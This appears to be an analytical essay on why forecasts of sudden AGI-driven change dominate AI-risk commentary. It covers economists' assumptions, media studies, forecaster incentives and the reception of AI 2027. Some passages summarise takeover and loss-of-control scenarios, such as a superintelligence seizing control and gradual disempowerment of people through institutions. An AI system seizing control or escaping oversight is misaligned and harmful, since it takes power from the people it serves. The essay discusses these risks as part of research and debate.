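Economists have been through a selection process of their own, followed by years of training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the training makes them worse at thinking about AGI, by which he means AI that can found and run companies, do research and pick up new skills as ambitious people do. He blames four habits:

- Economists divide inputs into labour and capital. They file AGI under capital, along with injection-moulding machines, although in many ways it would behave more like labour.
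- They assume that markets can settle at an equilibrium.
- They use GDP growth as a measure of change, though a cheap invention could transform the world without adding much to GDP.
- They concentrate on trades that benefit both sides and neglect the possibility that one side kills the other and takes its property.

His argument about equilibrium combines two familiar ideas. Adding workers doesn't use up the available work, because people keep finding new things worth doing. Companies also learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so building more of it would make it cheaper without exhausting demand. Companies would then build still more, and the price would never settle.

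One critic replied that supply can match demand at every moment in a growing market, and that economists are used to studying such growth. Their models already include the loop, and most of them produce explosive growth once machines can do every task. Byrnes's conclusion is compatible with economic theory, but the instincts economists acquire while learning the theory might keep them from reaching it.

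Karger and colleagues' survey offers a rough test of whether economics training is the main obstacle to expecting explosive growth. If it were, people without that training should expect much faster growth from the same AI. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the public gave a higher median growth forecast for the late 2040s than economists did, as Byrnes would predict, but only by one percentage point. Explosive growth would require at least another 15 points. Most of the gap between economists and the boldest AI insiders also separates those insiders from the general public.

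Byrnes could answer that growth forecasts are the wrong test, since he objects to using GDP. The AI in the survey's scenario may also be less capable than AI that runs its own companies. In discussion, he accepted that economists aren't uniquely to blame. He said that military people tend to picture AGI as a weapon, and that people who work on language models picture today's language models. Several economists who read his argument agreed with it, including a professor who said that colleagues assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool. However, economists who join a forum discussion about AGI are not a random sample of the profession.

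Selection may also affect what economists publish. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of three possible futures: slightly faster growth, an explosion of abundance, and human extinction. One commenter argued that economists have little to say about the last two. Economics studies scarcity, which doesn't apply if everyone is dead, and nobody has data from a world where thinking costs almost nothing. If economists mostly write about the future they can model, their published work will look more incremental than their beliefs. This probably isn't the main reason for their caution, though, because they also gave Karger and colleagues modest forecasts without being asked for a model.

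### Danger without sudden change

Selection for the fast-change view among AI-risk commentators would be much weaker if people who expect gradual change saw as much reason to worry as everyone else. People can worry about AI without expecting fast change, and some researchers have described how a catastrophe could come slowly.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk is a long series of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political and economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does. The paper leaves the question of how much damage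 would be too much to other work, so the accumulative hypothesis is hard to test.

The distinction also shows that the imbalance depends partly on whom one counts. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which leaves out the slow kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that his worries about existential risk were different from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on AI's social harms, and that he didn't consider hers "existentially serious". People who study bias, surveillance or misinformation are usually grouped under AI ethics. Many of their concerns are about ordinary AI systems and don't depend on superintelligence. If more of them counted as AI-risk commentators, the incremental view might look less rare.

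*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a different slow route. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well while responding less and less to what people want. Each step may be profitable or popular, and no AI has to rebel. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of wage earners has less reason to keep voters content. Some oil-rich states are already in a similar position.

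This directly challenges Hanson, who relies on competition to limit harm. A worker can leave a bad employer for a better one only while some employer needs workers. Where AI is cheaper, competition would push firms to replace people even if their owners would rather not. The challenge has limits, because in Hanson's scenario AI displaces people slowly, task by task, which would give them time to acquire shares in the machines or vote for a different arrangement.

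Even so, expecting a slow disaster doesn't make someone an incrementalist. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper and was also one of the 17 interviewees, found it highly plausible that the world could go from a more or less normal society to out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month.

Smith raises a related doubt from an economic perspective. His November 2026 essay reviews the dispute over whether an intelligence explosion is near, including an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Smith then says he has become "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion. He had already written that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. If he is right, people who reject the idea of an explosion still have to worry about living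 alongside such machines.

Charles Jones combines the incremental view with concern about AI risk. He expects weak links to hold back growth for a long time, but has reportedly estimated that the world should spend about 30 times as much as it does on making AI safe.

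## Why gradual forecasts get less public attention

People's writing about AI can be a poor guide to what they expect. Erdil, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion in the next few years is unlikely, but still wants governments to plan for one. Someone who thought it equally unlikely could spend a career writing about that possibility, and readers would probably assume the writer expected it.

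### Writing about the worst case

Suppose an author thinks fast change has a 10 percent chance and gradual change a 90 percent chance, and divides their articles in proportion to expected harm (each outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it would do). If fast change would do ten times as much harm as gradual change, 53 percent of the articles will be about fast change. If it would do a hundred times as much, 92 percent will. This rule is crude, because a sensible author would also consider where writing does the most good, but it shows that the share of articles about an outcome can be very different from how likely the author thinks it is.

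The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess risks in public, sums up the principle that a large enough possible harm justifies attention even if its probability is low. Governments have acted on a similar principle. According to the paper, people were discussing extinction from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

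In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which works on accountability for AI, say they think this reasoning gives a false impression of rigour. They object that if one counts virtually infinite future generations, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, and that such probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened. The second objection is stronger, because the argument doesn't need future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But if the true chance is one in a million, the figure is 8,000, and there are no past cases to show which probability is closer.

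Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that people who calculate risks this way tend to focus on dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. In their example of a longer chain, human rights violations erode democracy, countries fail to cooperate, and so they can't deal with an existential threat when one appears. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but say it gets far less attention. They accept that the bias needs empirical study. If it is real, slow disasters get less attention even when they would do as much damage as sudden ones.

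The size of the stakes can explain why people choose a topic, but not the probabilities they state. Christiano, Patel and the *AI 2027* team have all published forecasts with fast change at or near the centre, so the best-known commentators mostly write about what they expect. The stakes argument applies better to people with odds like Erdil's, and to officials who prepare for fast change without expecting it.

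### What newspapers cover

One might expect newspapers to be full of superintelligence and extinction, but the available counts suggest otherwise. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in more than one category:

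| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The exact shares are uncertain because the language model often disagreed with the human coders about categories, and paywalls or dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they found. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 50.6 and 7.2 percent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, again found that economic and environmental harms and malicious use led the coverage. In American coverage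 of AI system safety, right-leaning outlets tended to stress extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards in existing chatbots.

These studies classify texts by the kind of harm they describe and don't record how fast the change is expected to happen. An article about lost jobs counts as societal whether the losses are predicted over five years or fifty. Other classifications have the same gap. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, identify three dominant narratives about AI risk: existential danger, faster development as the route to abundance, and present-day harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small, and one of the studies it reviews sorts AI news into four narratives, none of them about gradual change. Researchers who sort texts by how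 dangerous they make AI sound won't find out how often the incremental view appears.

News coverage tends to be negative, at least in North America. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were negative. North American AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from other regions, but the gap shrank to five points once they adjusted for overall tone. Most of the negativity in North American AI coverage therefore seems to reflect how journalists there write about all subjects.

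Readers share negative news more. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites with posts on Facebook and Twitter. After they allowed for other features of the articles, negative ones got 1.91 times as many shares. This finding isn't specific to AI, and negativity doesn't clearly favour forecasts of fast change. A story about a biased hiring program or a closing call centre is also negative, and it fits the incremental view. The forecasts that should be shared less are those in which AI brings modest benefits over several decades.

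Even if alarming stories spread further, they may not displace people's other worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 British and American participants. Some read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. Reading five headlines in one sitting can't show the effect of years of coverage, and editors with limited space still have to choose which stories to run.

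### Which forecasters get a hearing

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, describes how a programme might choose between two experts. One confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years, while the other lists forces on both sides and thinks the status quo will probably continue. Tetlock thinks the producers would obviously pick the first. Begley reports in *why pundits get things wrong* that Tetlock also found pundits were less accurate the more the media celebrated them.

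The Saudi example combines a dramatic prediction with a confident manner, and there is separate evidence that confidence helps. In the three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared two fictional financial advisers and tended to prefer the overconfident one to the one whose stated probabilities were reasonably accurate. But an incrementalist can be confident too. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a worldview without attaching probabilities to it, while *AI 2027* gives wide ranges of dates. Only a single year from those ranges reached most people, because it was in the title.

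Tetlock's finding about accuracy also doesn't fully apply to AI. His experts forecast politics, where the status quo usually continued. Cautious forecasters have made the larger errors about AI's abilities.

Forecasters can also become famous for one correct prediction of disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) collects headlines about the quality of forecasts, nearly all of which concern extreme events. After the financial crisis, newspapers profiled economists who had foreseen it, under headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". People who hold the incremental view make predictions such as that the economy of 2026 will look much like that of 2025, and being right about this rarely earns them attention.

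Some forecasters have a financial reason to stand out. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, models forecasters whose employers pay them partly for publicity. Those whose pay depends most on publicity deviate most from the consensus, and twenty years of American growth forecasts fit the model. A forecast of 20 percent growth would stand out among economists, but a forecast of 3 percent would stand out among AI-risk commentators, so the rarity of the incremental view there may have helped the people who argue for it.

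### The reach of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025, which makes their reception useful to compare. According to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. 80,000 Hours also made a video about it. The AI Futures Project's own round-up of reactions includes a page-by-page YouTube recap with 575 comments.

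Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their essay's impact caught them "off guard" and that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book for 2027. *The Economist* also covered the argument. Nobody seems to have published comparable readership figures for the essay and *AI 2027*, so the evidence that *AI 2027* got more attention is mostly that it reached a vice president and a general audience on YouTube.

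The form of each work probably affects how much attention it gets. *AI 2027* is a story that a film-maker can follow scene by scene, with dates, characters and two endings, in which the developers either slow down or race ahead. *AI as Normal Technology* is a theory about why a technology's effects take time, and it declines on principle to offer a scenario for 2035. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books contain "wonderful stories", which makes superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Quartz calls the idea that AI is important but ultimately ordinary "far less quotable" than salvation or extinction.

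Kokotajlo's reputation also drew attention to *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours gives his 2021 predictions as a reason to take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that those predictions were eerily accurate about the technology, but say that the ones about its social effects mostly got the direction wrong. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. His record of predicting AI's abilities has therefore drawn attention to forecasts of its social effects, which he has predicted much less accurately.

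A forecast can reach people without persuading them. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, says that readers broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and cites Vance's interview as an example. Someone can finish *AI 2027* worried about China without accepting that superintelligence is a few years away.

### Whether talk of superintelligence serves AI companies

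James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence spreads because it suits powerful companies. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he points out that some of the loudest warnings come from people who are building the technology, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He argues that the warnings make companies look like humanity's indispensable guardians, justify enormous valuations and draw attention away from harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Journalists add to this when they present each improved chatbot as a step towards AGI, often using the companies as sources.

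Quartz argues that a technology that takes decades to pay off won't help a company raise billions this quarter. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for investors to worry about, because it threatens profits only if AI escapes control, and in that case profits would no longer matter.

But many people who warn of superintelligence want to stop the companies. In a text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, calls for international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development and complains that AI labs are "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way." That is hard to read as marketing. Christiano and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have also backed measures that could slow development.

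O'Sullivan's examples of political influence also both support and weaken his argument. He cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which put its heaviest obligations on developers of the largest models and required them to share technical information with the government. The order may have distracted officials from workplace surveillance, as he argues, but it also burdened the companies that were supposed to benefit. President Trump later rescinded the order.

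The reply is stronger on motives than on effects. An opponent who says a company will soon build something more intelligent than any human is, in a sense, advertising the company's product. So warnings could help AI companies raise money even if the people giving them want to shut those companies down. O'Sullivan shows that the story fits the companies' interests, but he doesn't measure how much coverage the companies cause or what would have appeared without them.

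One part of the argument is out of date. O'Sullivan says that predictions of AGI in five to 20 years have stayed surprisingly stable, near enough to attract investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. Less than a year later, several leading commentators were naming 2027. A forecast for a date only a few months away does little to postpone accountability, because people can soon check it.

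### A view that needs no movement

The incremental view may also be easy to miss because most institutions already assume it. Most government and private forecasts of American growth are even lower than those of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed. An agency that forecasts 2 percent growth publishes its figures without explaining why AI won't raise growth to 20 percent, so its staff aren't counted as commentators on AI. People who expect ordinary growth also have less reason to argue in public than people who want governments to prepare for an upheaval, because they don't need existing plans to change.

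Narayanan and Kapoor say that their way of thinking about AI and society is "widely shared, albeit implicitly", and that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. The shared idea, as they describe it, is that AI's benefits and risks come from its use and that people can shape them along the way. A reader could accept that and still expect companies to adopt AI everywhere within three years, so agreement with the framework is weak evidence that people expect change to take decades.

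Official growth forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who projects 2 percent may have considered explosive growth and rejected it, or may simply have extended the recent trend. Only the first forecaster holds the incremental view. Governments can also promise a revolution in their AI strategies while budgeting for ordinary growth. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study which found that AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

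The bolder picture may well dominate writing specifically about AI. *WHO and artificial intelligence* states that academic literature and public debate "largely reproduce" what it calls strong narratives. These include human-like machines and superintelligence, but also AI as a transformative force that requires urgent action. That breadth may be why the claim seems to conflict with the newspaper counts, in which existential risk comes a distant fifth.

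### Pinker and Alexander

A well-known sceptic can get public attention. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that podcasters and debating societies then sent him many offers to host it. Pinker declined in an open letter published in the magazine Quillette, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander agreed about debates but replied at length in October, and Pinker answered in November with an essay that Quillette lists as a 52-minute read.

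Alexander complains that Pinker has doubted further progress at one generation of AI after another. In 2023, for example, Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches human level. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker points out that 2027 was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that the scenario's writers gave somewhat later median dates.

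The exchange is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Pinker was a famous author long before he wrote about AI, so the offers reflect demand for Pinker more than for gradual forecasts. The two men also argue mostly about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea and whether it would be dangerous. The podcasters were not offering to host a debate about how long hospitals and factories will take to reorganise around AI, which is the question where the incremental view has most of its evidence.
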